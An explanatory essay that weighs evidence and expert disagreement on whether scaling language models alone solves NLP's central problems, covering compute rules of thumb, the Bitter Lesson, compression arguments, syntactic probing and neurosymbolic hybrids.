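# Does scale alone solve the central problems of natural language processing? Evidence and expert disagreement

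## What the claim says and which problems it covers

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds programs to work with human language, for example by translating, answering questions, summarising documents or holding a conversation. Its main tool today is the language model, a neural network that predicts text. Language models have improved a great deal as developers made them larger and trained them on more text with more computing power. Some researchers expect that continuing to scale models up in this way will solve every important problem in the field. Others think that at least some problems need something different, such as built-in knowledge of linguistic structure, contact with the physical world, or new ways of learning.

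The most explicit version of the optimistic claim comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey that Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) conducted in May and June 2022. They asked researchers whether they agreed that larger versions of "established existing techniques" would be enough to "practically solve" any important real-world problem in NLP, given the computing power and data that "could come to exist this century". Of those who took a side, 17 percent agreed. Michael and colleagues described the statement as a strong version of the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods which exploit computing power are the most effective in the long run.

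The statement is looser than it looks, and to see where it gives, one needs to know roughly how developers make a language model.

### Training a model and making it bigger

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or parts of words) and, at each position, outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining starts from random parameters. The training program feeds in text and compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows. The loss, which measures the model's error, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged over the text. For a single token, the loss is about 1.39 if that probability was one in four and 0.69 if it was one in two. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts all the parameters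 slightly to reduce the loss.

Training repeats this step many times. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports on six models whose data and code the team released. It describes 1.1 million such steps for a model of 32 billion parameters, with about 20 million tokens in each batch. The team then continued training with the same objective on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text, before using reinforcement learning on some of its models. In reinforcement learning, the model acts in an environment, such as a search engine, a simulated user or a sandbox for running code. A verifier scores the outcome, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

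Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes the stages in the same way in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Loss measures how well the raw pretrained model compresses text and does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan assigns solving science problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful assistant to the reinforcement-learning stage.

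Scaling up pretraining means increasing the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D) and the compute (C), the count of arithmetic operations. A rule of thumb ties them together:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Kaplan and colleagues used the rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and an appendix to *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, gives a short derivation. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the parameters takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six. For the K2-Horizon model, 32.2 billion parameters × 21.9 trillion tokens × 6 is about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The rule leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it, which would add roughly a tenth to the K2-Horizon total.

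Many current models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters, so only those active parameters count toward training compute. One example is V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which implies about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations.

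The formula covers pretraining. Reinforcement learning takes additional compute, and so does using the trained model, because a reasoning model writes out long working before it answers and often does better when allowed to write more. Part of the dispute is whether this additional compute counts as "scale".

### The 2022 statement, phrase by phrase

Respondents had four degrees of agreement to choose from and no neutral option, but they could also mark a statement as ill-posed. Michael and colleagues warned that many of their questions can be read in several ways. Four phrases in this statement are vague enough that a respondent's answer could change from agree to disagree depending on how they are read.

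The claim covers resources that "could come to exist this century", so somebody who doubts that ten times today's compute would be enough can still answer yes, because a millionfold increase might arrive by 2100. Data is harder to judge. The existing text in a small language will never run to trillions of tokens, but people or machines can write more. The K2 Team generated about 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining text synthetically. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports a more cautious approach, filtering out text from weaker models and poor machine translations as a hidden form of duplication. If synthetic text counts as new data, the supply has no obvious limit. But a respondent who cares about small languages and thinks such text is mostly repetition should answer no, without needing to consider technique.

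What counts as "established existing techniques" depends on the date and on how narrowly a technique is defined. Almost everything since 2022 qualifies if the technique is "a neural network trained on a lot of examples", but almost nothing does if it is an exact recipe. Reinforcement learning is a borderline case. It was an old method by 2022, but another statement in the same survey named it alongside language modelling as a recent development in large-scale machine learning. Reasoning models built with it came later. A respondent who had such models in mind as a natural extension of existing techniques could answer yes, and one who was thinking of the language models of the day could answer no, without disagreeing about any facts.

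Whether a problem is "practically" solved depends on what the test scores show and how much failure is acceptable. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing would give 25 percent, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Scores then stopped rising because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score cannot go much above 93 percent. MMLU is no longer useful for measuring progress, but that does not mean its subject matter is solved. DeepSeek-AI says V4.1-Flash can handle over 95 percent of real-world tasks, but failing one task in twenty, while fine for first drafts, is unacceptable for prescriptions.

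The scaling statement covers "any important real-world problem", so a person can reject it over a single important problem that they think scaling won't solve. People will differ on which problems are important; a speaker of a small language has reason to rank its translation higher than an American software company does. Two neighbouring statements in the survey were that explicit linguistic structure, or strong inductive biases designed by experts (assumptions built into a model before it sees data), would be necessary for *some* important problems. Agreeing with either seems to conflict with the scaling statement, though not strictly, because syntax trees and semantic graphs were established techniques long before 2022 and somebody could propose scaling those. A person could also reject all three statements if they think the field needs a new way of learning.

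### Two senses of "scale alone", and a date

In the narrow sense, scale alone means using the same model design and training recipe with more parameters, data and compute. K2-Horizon provides a fairly clean example of increasing only model size. The K2 Team pretrained models of 3.7, 7 and 32 billion parameters on the same 22 trillion tokens. The recipe was not quite identical, because larger models train best with smaller updates. The team therefore lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from 4 × 10⁻⁴ for the 3.7-billion-parameter model to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the 32-billion-parameter model.

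In the broad sense, "scale alone" means applying more resources to any technique established by a stated date, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Without a date, every new method would become an existing technique as soon as it succeeded, and no event could count against the claim. If the date is mid-2022, the claim is a forecast that the following years can test. A later date, such as December 2026, makes the forecast easier to satisfy because it permits more techniques.

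DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a reasoning model from 2026, shows how much can turn on this. Its main parts, set against the two dates, look like this:

| Part of DeepSeek-V4-Pro | What it is for | Mid-2022 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer network, next-token pretraining | Basic design and training | Established | Established |
| Mixture of experts | More parameters for the same compute | Established | Established |
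| Muon optimiser | Faster, steadier training | Did not exist | In use at scale |
| Compressed attention | Cheaper handling of long texts | Did not exist | New |
| Constrained hyper-connections | Stronger links between layers | Did not exist | New |
| Reinforcement learning for mathematics, code and agents | Reasoning and acting | General method only | Established |

Measured against the 2022 date, V4-Pro is plainly not scale alone in the narrow sense, but there is room to argue in the broad sense. A defender of the 2022 statement can argue that the new attention design only saves computation. At a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the operations per token that its predecessor needed, and better hardware could presumably supply a factor of four before 2100. *DeepSeek-V4* treats the standard design, whose computation grows with the square of the text's length, as a barrier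 to very long reasoning, but more compute could in principle remove that barrier. Reinforcement learning is harder to dismiss as a saving, because it changes what training rewards. Next-token prediction with vastly more compute might have achieved the same results, but V4-Pro is no evidence that it would have. V4-Pro therefore seems best described as scale plus at least one substantial new method.

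Much of the objection no longer applies in 2026. For V4.1-Flash, which followed in September, DeepSeek-AI used no new algorithm after pretraining, only imitation of worked examples, reinforcement learning and distillation (training one model on the outputs of others). The company credits essentially all of the gains at that stage to synthetic tasks that were more numerous, more varied and easier to verify. Scores on coding benchmarks kept rising as reinforcement learning continued. This is scale in the broad sense, although it takes more skilled engineering to build a task with a reliable automatic check than the phrase "more data" suggests. The architecture had also changed again, so only the training after pretraining clearly passes the test.

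### The central problems

The phrase "any important problem" covers too many problems to check one by one. Most of the argument between the camps is about five problems, and it helps to define in advance what would count as solving each.

- Reasoning. A system solves this if it reaches correct conclusions over many steps, in mathematics, logic, planning or questions of cause and effect, on problems that were not in its training data. It should also keep doing so when someone changes the names, the numbers or the wording.
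- Generalising to new combinations. A person who knows "jump" and "twice" understands "jump twice" on first hearing. Solving the problem means being as accurate on unseen combinations of familiar words and rules as on combinations that were in the training data.
- Factual accuracy. What the system asserts should be true, or it should decline to answer, often enough that users can rely on it without checking, and for obscure facts as well as famous ones. A model that can search for the answer faces an easier test than one that works from memory, so results need to specify which.
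- Languages with little text. Someone who writes in such a language should get translations and answers about as good as an English speaker gets. A high average over many languages is not enough, because the large ones can hide the failures.
- Understanding. Here there is no agreed finishing line, and Michael and colleagues gave it separate statements in which they deliberately left "understand" undefined. For some researchers, behaving correctly across a wide enough range of situations would be sufficient. Others require grounding, a connection between words and the things, perceptions or actions they are about, and for them a perfect score on text would not settle the matter.

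Lists like this one go out of date. In May 2023, in *Has It All Been Solved?*, Ignat, Jin and colleagues (2023) listed 45 research directions in 14 areas that, in their view, large language models did not solve. They were members of a University of Michigan laboratory writing largely for doctoral students, and they chose topics that a university could afford to study. They also left out the development of language models. Their list therefore records what looked unsolved in 2023 and is a poor guide to which problems scaling cannot solve.

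Several entries on the 2023 list have since changed. Ignat and colleagues described models that often made obvious mistakes in numerical and logical reasoning and needed careful prompting. V4.1-Flash scored 93 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before any reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-AI reports high accuracy in mathematics and competitive programming after that training. The list also included a lack of effective methods for cleaning collections of more than 700 billion tokens. K2-Horizon's 22 trillion tokens are about thirty times that, and its team published the pipelines that prepared them. Another entry was limited memory, and both DeepSeek models accept a million tokens at once.

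Hallucination, the production of fluent falsehoods, was on the list and still belongs there. In DeepSeek's own tests, three of its 2026 models scored between 30 and 55 percent on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, and between 43 and 51 percent on MultiLoKo, a multilingual test of knowledge. The models were tested straight from pretraining, so the scores measure recall rather than what a finished product with a search tool would achieve. Ignat and colleagues also wanted models that learn language from as little data as a child does, but the field has gone the other way. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion.

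## The case that scale is enough

Some of the firmest believers in scale have held senior posts at the companies that build language models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he still held the view set out in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It holds that clever new techniques matter very little and about seven other things matter a great deal. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* lists compute first, followed by the amount of data and then its quality and distribution. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, argued in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that artificial general intelligence rests on Transformers, scaled-up pretraining and reasoning, all of which already exist.

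Both claims are about scale in the broad sense. Amodei's document was not specifically about language models and also covered the reinforcement learning behind game-playing systems. McGrew expected pretraining to hit diminishing returns in 2025 and reasoning to take over.

A doubter did the enthusiasts the service of writing their argument out in steps. The essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, begins with the expectation that loss will go on falling. Combined with what the enthusiasts themselves wrote, the case has four premises:

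1. Loss falls predictably as parameters, data and compute grow.
2. Predicting text well requires the abilities that went into writing it.
3. Enough data and compute will exist.
4. General methods that exploit computation overtake methods built on human knowledge of the subject.

If loss keeps falling and the resources remain available, models will eventually predict text extremely well. If predicting text that well requires real ability, the models will have it. The premise about general methods supports the case separately, by giving a reason to doubt that a hand-built alternative will reach that ability first.

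### Sutton's four histories

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws the premise about general methods from seventy years of AI research. The cost of computation falls exponentially, but researchers plan as if the amount available were fixed. Under that assumption, the obvious way to improve a program is to add what people know about the subject. This works for a while, but when far more computation becomes available, the added knowledge tends to complicate the program in ways that keep it from using that computation well.

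Most computer chess researchers had tried to exploit human understanding of the game, but the methods that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Go followed the same course about twenty years later, though learning played a larger part, as programs learned to estimate how good a position was by playing against themselves. In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes, and neural networks later replaced them.

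The essay appeared a month after GPT-2, but Sutton does not mention language models. He discusses language only through speech recognition, where the success of statistical methods led, over decades, to a similar change across natural language processing. His general claim is about two families of methods, search and learning, which can use any amount of computation. This does not imply that enlarging an existing network is enough. Researchers did not succeed at Go, for example, by enlarging the knowledge-heavy programs of the 1990s. The lesson is also compatible with some built-in assumptions, since the vision networks that Sutton praises use convolution, which applies the same pattern detector at every position in an image.

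One line in Sutton's argument fits language models badly. He wanted systems that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", but a network trained on trillions of words of human writing looks more like the second kind. He later criticised language models on related grounds.

Sutton's four histories are suggestive evidence, but he chose them because they fit, and he does not count the subjects where expert knowledge kept its lead. The premise would be weakened if a system with hand-built linguistic knowledge overtook a general method and stayed ahead while compute grew a thousandfold. In language, general methods have mostly overtaken hand-built systems instead. Gwern Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that whole subfields had basically died, such as text style transfer (rewriting a passage in a different manner), which large general models had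 made redundant. But using a lot of computation is evidently not enough to make a method win, since Branwen also reported that automated searches for better network designs, which use a lot of compute and need little human expertise, had turned out to be a waste compared with enlarging a standard model.

### The scaling hypothesis

Branwen, an independent writer, had set out the theory two years earlier in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a response to GPT-3. That model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI had changed little else. Branwen had expected the gains to tail off by about 100 billion parameters. Instead the loss stayed on its predicted curve, and GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do.

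The strong hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can train larger and larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Branwen attributed to the laboratory DeepMind a weak hypothesis that compute is essential, but people still have to find the right algorithms piece by piece. Someone who holds the weak hypothesis could reject the 2022 survey statement and still want as much compute as possible.

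For the falling loss, Branwen used a formula that OpenAI had fitted to its models:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here L is the loss and C is the compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times more compute would give 1.24. Every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about a tenth.

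GPT-3's loss was about a quarter lower than GPT-2's. Branwen's essay gives the drop as half, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second uses natural logarithms. In natural-log units, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3. If anything, the smaller improvement in prediction makes the new abilities more surprising. It also shows how little one can infer about abilities from the formula. In the essay's question-and-answer passage, Branwen answered "I don't know" to the question of what a further drop would bring, and knew of nobody who did.

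The premise about loss can be tested empirically. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes the relation between scale and performance as often regular enough to call a law. Evidence against the premise would be a series of well-trained models, built with the same recipe, whose loss levelled off above the curve. Recent progress tests the premise less directly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025, but they track loss over time rather than against scale, and a better recipe would also lower it.

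The premise about resources is harder to refute because it could come true at any time this century. GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Kaplan gives 10²⁶ as the ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which is roughly 320 times as many. In 2020, Branwen thought increases of a hundred to a thousand times were affordable, since GPT-3 had cost only around $5 million. The premise would fail if computation stopped getting cheaper, if buyers stopped paying for it, or if useful text ran out first. Branwen took the last possibility seriously because traces of careful reasoning might be so sparse in ordinary writing that learning from them would require more text than exists.

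### Why predicting a text is compressing it

The argument from compression is meant to explain why lower loss should bring intelligence at all. It starts from a result in information theory that nobody disputes, and a text in an alphabet of four symbols is enough to show it:

ABACABAD

A sender who knows nothing about the text can give each symbol a two-bit code, so the message takes 16 bits. A model that has learned only how common the symbols are gives A a probability of 1/2, B 1/4, and C and D 1/8 each. The ideal code for a symbol with probability p is −log₂ p bits long, so A gets one bit, B two, and C and D three. The codes could be 0, 10, 110 and 111, and the message then takes 14 bits.

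A better model has learned that every other symbol is A. It predicts those symbols with certainty, so the sender transmits nothing for them. For each remaining symbol, it gives B a probability of 1/2 and C and D 1/4 each, with the codes 0, 10 and 11. The whole message is now six bits, 010011. The receiver runs the same model, so it can fill in the first A, read 0 as B, fill in the next A, read 10 as C, and continue to the end.

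The average number of bits per symbol is the loss in different units. Multiplying it by 0.693 converts it to natural logarithms, giving 1.39 for the ignorant sender, 1.21 for the frequency model and 0.52 for the model that found the pattern. Real probabilities are seldom exact halves or quarters, but arithmetic coding gets within a couple of bits of the ideal total even for long texts (Greene, 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*). A compressor can also serve as a predictor, because a code that uses n bits for a symbol treats it as having a probability of 2⁻ⁿ.

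However, the receiver also needs the model. A model that had stored ABACABAD would reduce the message to nothing, but only because the model already contained the text. This is one reason to measure loss on text that was not used in training, where storage helps only if the same passages recur. To do well on new text, a model has to find something that old and new text share, such as the alternating As.

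The mathematics does not show whether the shared structure includes reasoning and knowledge of the world. On that question, Branwen's essay has a sketch of what a model learns as its error falls. The numbers in it are rough illustrations.

| Bits per character | What the model has picked up |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing; every character is equally likely |
| About 5 | How common letters and spaces are |
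| 3–4 | Which words exist, punctuation, plurals |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1–2 | Pronouns and genre; a few sentences can pass as human |
| About 0.7 | As much as a human reader who guesses the next character |

A language model makes large, easy gains first. After that, abilities that matter a great deal to a reader barely reduce its average prediction error. In Branwen's example, "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things", a model that guesses randomly between "he" and "she" wastes one bit, or less than 0.02 bits per character over a sentence of ordinary length. Keeping track of who is dead, or knowing that ice cream in a freezer will not melt, reduces the average by far less. Branwen concluded that the last bits are the deepest, because once a model has learned the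 surface regularities, it can improve only through understanding.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team similarly treated pretraining as compression, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, and linked it to Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours the shortest programs able to reproduce the data. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist took the idea further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that modern AI only looks like a collection of techniques aimed at particular abilities. Pachocki argued that these techniques are "mostly *harnessing*" the intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly argues that pretraining supplies knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding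 software lets the model apply it.

If Pachocki is right, reinforcement learning is less of an addition to scale than it seems, and the case for "scale alone" is somewhat stronger, even in the narrow sense. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that a measure of pretraining leaves out at least half of what matters. The base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in OpenAI's figures despite being almost three years apart, so Mowshowitz credits nearly all of the company's progress in that period to reasoning and to training after pretraining.

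Pachocki could reply that the ability was already latent in GPT-4 and took three years to bring out. But that reply would fit any result unless there is a limit to how much ability can be brought out of a given base model. A testable version is that further reinforcement learning on a base model stops helping at some level of ability, and that this level is higher for base models with lower loss. It would then count against Pachocki if reinforcement learning brought a base model with high loss all the way to the level of one with much lower loss.

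### Who did it?

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for a link between prediction and ability in a 2023 conversation transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*. Sutskever said that a network that learns to predict the next word accurately across many different texts is learning a model of the world. In Sutskever's example, the model has to predict the murderer's name on the last page of a detective novel, just as the detective is about to reveal it to everyone gathered.

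Suppose a detective novel is 100,000 tokens long and has six suspects. A model that gives each suspect an equal chance has a loss of 2.6 bits on the murderer's name. A model that has followed the clues and is 90 percent sure of the right name has a loss of about 0.15 bits. So the best possible predictor of detective novels must be able to solve them as far as the clues allow, and to that extent the premise is close to a logical truth. But averaged over the book, the improvement is only about 0.00002 bits per token, and predicting the author's commas slightly better could reduce the loss more. A falling average loss therefore cannot show that a model has learned to solve murders, and training pushes it only weakly toward doing so.

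The model may also learn to predict the culprit's name without using the clues. The culprit in a detective novel is seldom the obvious suspect, and summaries of famous plots are all over the internet. If genre habits alone raise the probability of the right name from one in six to one in three, the model's loss on that name falls by one bit, about two fifths of the reduction it would get from solving the case. More generally, *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would get better at text that sounds like the product of abstract reasoning, but that this would be of little use.

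Branwen accepts that networks favour easy solutions and learn shortcuts first, but argues that shortcuts become inefficient when the data is large and varied enough. A model can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, so at first memorising is more efficient. But there are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, and a model with 32 billion parameters cannot hold them all. At some point the procedure takes less space than the memorised sums, and training should favour it. For the detective novel, genre habits reduce the prediction loss by one bit, and any further reduction has to come from the clues.

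This is a good answer for skills that text constantly requires, but a weaker one for rare skills. Branwen partly concedes this in a 2022 essay, writing that a model will memorise an enormous number of facts before reasoning is worth learning, because facts reduce the loss often and reasoning only occasionally. The reply also depends on the truth being what predicts best. Branwen writes that "truth is one and error many", which works for scattered mistakes. But a misconception that millions of people share is just as predictable as a fact, and a model that predicts their writing well will reproduce it.

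In another 2023 interview, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever disagreed with those who worry that a system trained to predict people can at best equal them, though he also said that the existing approach was probably not quite the final form of general AI. Predicting text can require more ability than its writer could have shown on the spot. For example, the last line of a proof may have taken ten years to find, and a model that could predict it from the first page would be a better mathematician than the person who wrote it.

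The premise could therefore hold for the best possible predictor but fail for the predictors that developers can actually train. Unpublished detective stories would allow a fair test. An experimenter could change one clue so that a different suspect is guilty, leave the style and the cast alone, and see whether the suspect the model rates most likely changes too. If models kept getting better at predicting text in general but their choice of suspect still followed the conventions of the genre, that would be evidence against the premise.

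## The case that linguistic structure or grounding is needed

The enthusiasts expect a large enough model to learn from text whatever grammar, logic and knowledge of the world it needs. Three groups of sceptics disagree. The first holds that a system needs explicit representations of meaning and of syntax (the way words group into phrases and clauses). The second holds that it needs parts or built-in assumptions that people have designed, such as a program that follows exact rules of logic. The third holds that no amount of text can yield meaning, because meaning connects words to things outside the text. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. For example, a hand-written grammar represents syntax explicitly but doesn't connect words to things in the world.

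### Why grammar might have to be built in

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, from the Stanford NLP Group, uses the example *The chef who ran to the store was out of food*. The words "the store was out of food" appear in sequence, but the chef is the one who has run out. Readers understand this because they group the words into a tree, in which "who ran to the store" modifies "chef", and "chef" attaches directly to "was". Subject-verb agreement also depends on this structure. In *the keys to the cabinet are*, the verb is plural because of "keys", although "cabinet" is closer.

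English speakers can tell that Noam Chomsky's best-known example, *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, is grammatical, even though it is nonsense and its words are highly unlikely to occur together. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) cites the sentence as evidence that syntax is autonomous, meaning that words can be linked grammatically however improbable the combination. A system that learned only which words tend to follow which would lack speakers' ability to recognize such sentences as grammatical.

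Cognitive scientists have made a similar complaint about concepts. Lake and Murphy (2021) call for more structure, more consistent abstract reasoning, and more robust ways of combining concepts. Piantadosi and Hill cite their critique in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), though they defend the models on the whole.

All this is good reason to think that a competent system must represent something like a tree, but a network might learn to build one without engineers supplying it.

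### Looking for trees inside a model

A language model stores each word of a sentence as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and revises it layer by layer. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether the positions of these vectors encode the tree. Their tool, the structural probe, relies on counting links. In the chef sentence, "chef" and "was" are one link apart, despite the five words between them. "Store" and "was" are neighbours in the sentence but four links apart in the tree (store–to–ran–chef–was). The probe is a single matrix B, fitted so that for any two words i and j

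‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between i and j

where h is a word's vector. To read off the tree of a new sentence, the researchers apply B to its vectors and connect all the words using the links with the smallest total length. The score is the share of the links in the linguists' tree that also appear in this one.

The language models are not trained on syntax trees, but the probe is, so it might learn some grammar itself. Hewitt and Manning therefore compared their results with baselines that had not learned grammar. Linking every word to the next one recovered 48.9 percent of the links in their Wall Street Journal sentences. The probe recovered 59.8 percent from a network whose context-processing layer had random weights, and 82.5 percent from BERT-large, a Google model trained to fill in missing words.

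In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on five models, using a probe that compresses each vector to 64 numbers. They fitted the probe on about 800,000 links and scored it on another 34,000. Their control was a model that other researchers had trained on sentences with the words in random order.

| Model | How it reads a sentence | Links recovered |
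|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Both directions | 81.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | Both directions | 78.8% |
| GPT-J-6B | Left to right | 78.3% |
| GPT-2-base | Left to right | 77.6% |
| ModernBERT-base | Both directions | 76.2% |
| RoBERTa-Shuffle | Both directions, trained on scrambled sentences | 9.3% |

Models evidently learn almost nothing about the trees from which words occur together in a sentence, so they must learn them from ordered text. Comparison with the 9.3 percent figure makes the other models look better than they are, though, because simply linking neighbouring words would recover about half the links. Measured from that baseline, BERT-base closes nearly two thirds of the remaining gap to the linguists' trees.

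GPT-J has roughly fifty times as many parameters as GPT-2-base but recovered less than one percentage point more. This could mean that enlarging a model adds little syntax, or that the smaller model already had most of it and the probe cannot detect the rest.

Errors are less common in set phrases than in links between clauses, such as "the cookies burned because I forgot them". Accuracy falls as the distance between two words grows. At a given distance, it is lower for relations whose governing word can be one of many dissimilar words. Vigneaux and colleagues treat this as a limit on abstraction, since a grammatical rule should apply whatever words fill it.

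Diego-Simón and colleagues found similar weaknesses in BERT-large and two models with seven billion parameters each. Separating the subject and verb by three words, as in *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, cut the probe's accuracy by about 40 percentage points. For links ten levels deep in the tree, the probe did no better than a reading of the raw vectors. The predictability of the words made little difference, as one would hope if the models had learned something like Chomsky's autonomous syntax. People also have trouble with nested sentences such as *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves*.

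A probe shows that the information is present, but Vigneaux and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet proved that the model uses it. An experimenter could test this by altering the part of the vectors that the probe reads and checking whether the model starts to get verbs wrong.

Even so, the claim that people must supply syntax to a system looks weak for English. The same results could support the weaker claim that a system must have syntactic structure, even if it learns that structure from text. The 2022 survey's statement that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary does not clearly distinguish between these claims. The probing results also provide little evidence about languages with freer word order or much less available text.

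### Marcus's case for hybrids

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for some 25 years that AI needs neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic programs. Symbolic programs apply explicit rules to symbols. Long multiplication, for example, follows such rules and gives the right answer for any two numbers, including pairs nobody has multiplied before. Neural networks recognise patterns well, but Marcus considers them too erratic for tasks in which every step must be exact.

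Marcus now believes that the industry has moved toward his position. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) argued that the leading companies were moving toward neurosymbolic hybrids without admitting it. After the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked in 2026, he pointed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to a central 3,167-line file that is largely one IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points. He concluded that Claude Code owes its advantage to being neurosymbolic and not to scaling. In a post that May, he called the trend "absolute vindication" (Marcus, 2026).

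Some experiments support hybrids. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes work by Timothy Duggan and colleagues in which a hybrid used nearly a hundred times less energy than the purely neural system it was compared with. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a solver that Case and Danger wrote, without a neural network, for a set of abstract reasoning puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. The solver scored 13.33 percent on the public puzzles and cost $0.000035 per puzzle. Combining it with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest produced a score of 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard, higher than either achieved alone.

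These are good results for reducing electricity costs, but they are weaker evidence that symbolic parts are *necessary*. Marcus admits that the energy-saving system was built for one purpose, and the puzzle contest restricts the hardware. A factor of a hundred is also small compared with the century of growth in computing power that the 2022 survey statement allowed.

### Models that call interpreters and proof checkers

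A general language model is harder to classify when it calls a code interpreter to run programs, or a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. In Marcus's view, a model that calls code relies on symbolic AI for an important part of the work. One can equally describe it as a general model that has learned to use tools, since nobody built a theory of the subject into it and the model determines when to write a program and what the program should do. Both descriptions are accurate, so the dispute is about whether the model or the tool is responsible for the ability.

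Marcus is right that Claude Code is neurosymbolic if a long conditional in the surrounding program is enough to make it so. But ordinary software is symbolic throughout, so by that standard nearly every product with a language model inside it qualifies. The conditional doesn't settle the stronger claim, that the symbolic part matters more than scaling does. Testing that claim requires changing the model while keeping the surrounding program the same, and vice versa.

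Mathematics comes closer to a test because the role of the checker there changed within about two years. A participant in a Lean community (2025) discussion recalled that in 2024 Lean had been the only way for an AI system to do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said this was starting to change. In 2026 OpenAI announced new results from an internal version of its Astra model. According to the announcement, quoted in *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs*, the model first found the arguments, using tokens that would have cost roughly $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, and the model translated each argument into Lean only after that. On that account, formalising the finished arguments did not produce the ideas in them.

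Formal checking makes the results easier to trust. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledges that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* argues for formal verification because a model's step-by-step reasoning can sound logical without being a proof. In mathematics, then, the evidence for the hybrid view is stronger on reliability than on discovery.

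If training rewards a model for proofs that Lean accepts or code that passes its tests, a symbolic program has helped train the model, even if the finished model never calls one. A fair test of scale alone would have to remove these tools from both training and use, and follow several generations of models.

If the hybrid view is right, models without symbolic help should level off, and improving the symbolic parts should help more than enlarging the network. If these systems are better described as general models using tools, the advantage from tools should shrink as models improve, and a weak model should gain little from a strong model's tools. Suppose an old model solves 20 percent of a set of problems alone and 50 percent with an interpreter. If its successor solves 60 percent alone and 65 percent with the interpreter, most of the ability is in the network. If the successor solves 25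 percent alone and 85 percent with the interpreter, the result favors Marcus's view. The Astra results look more like the first case, at least for finding proofs.

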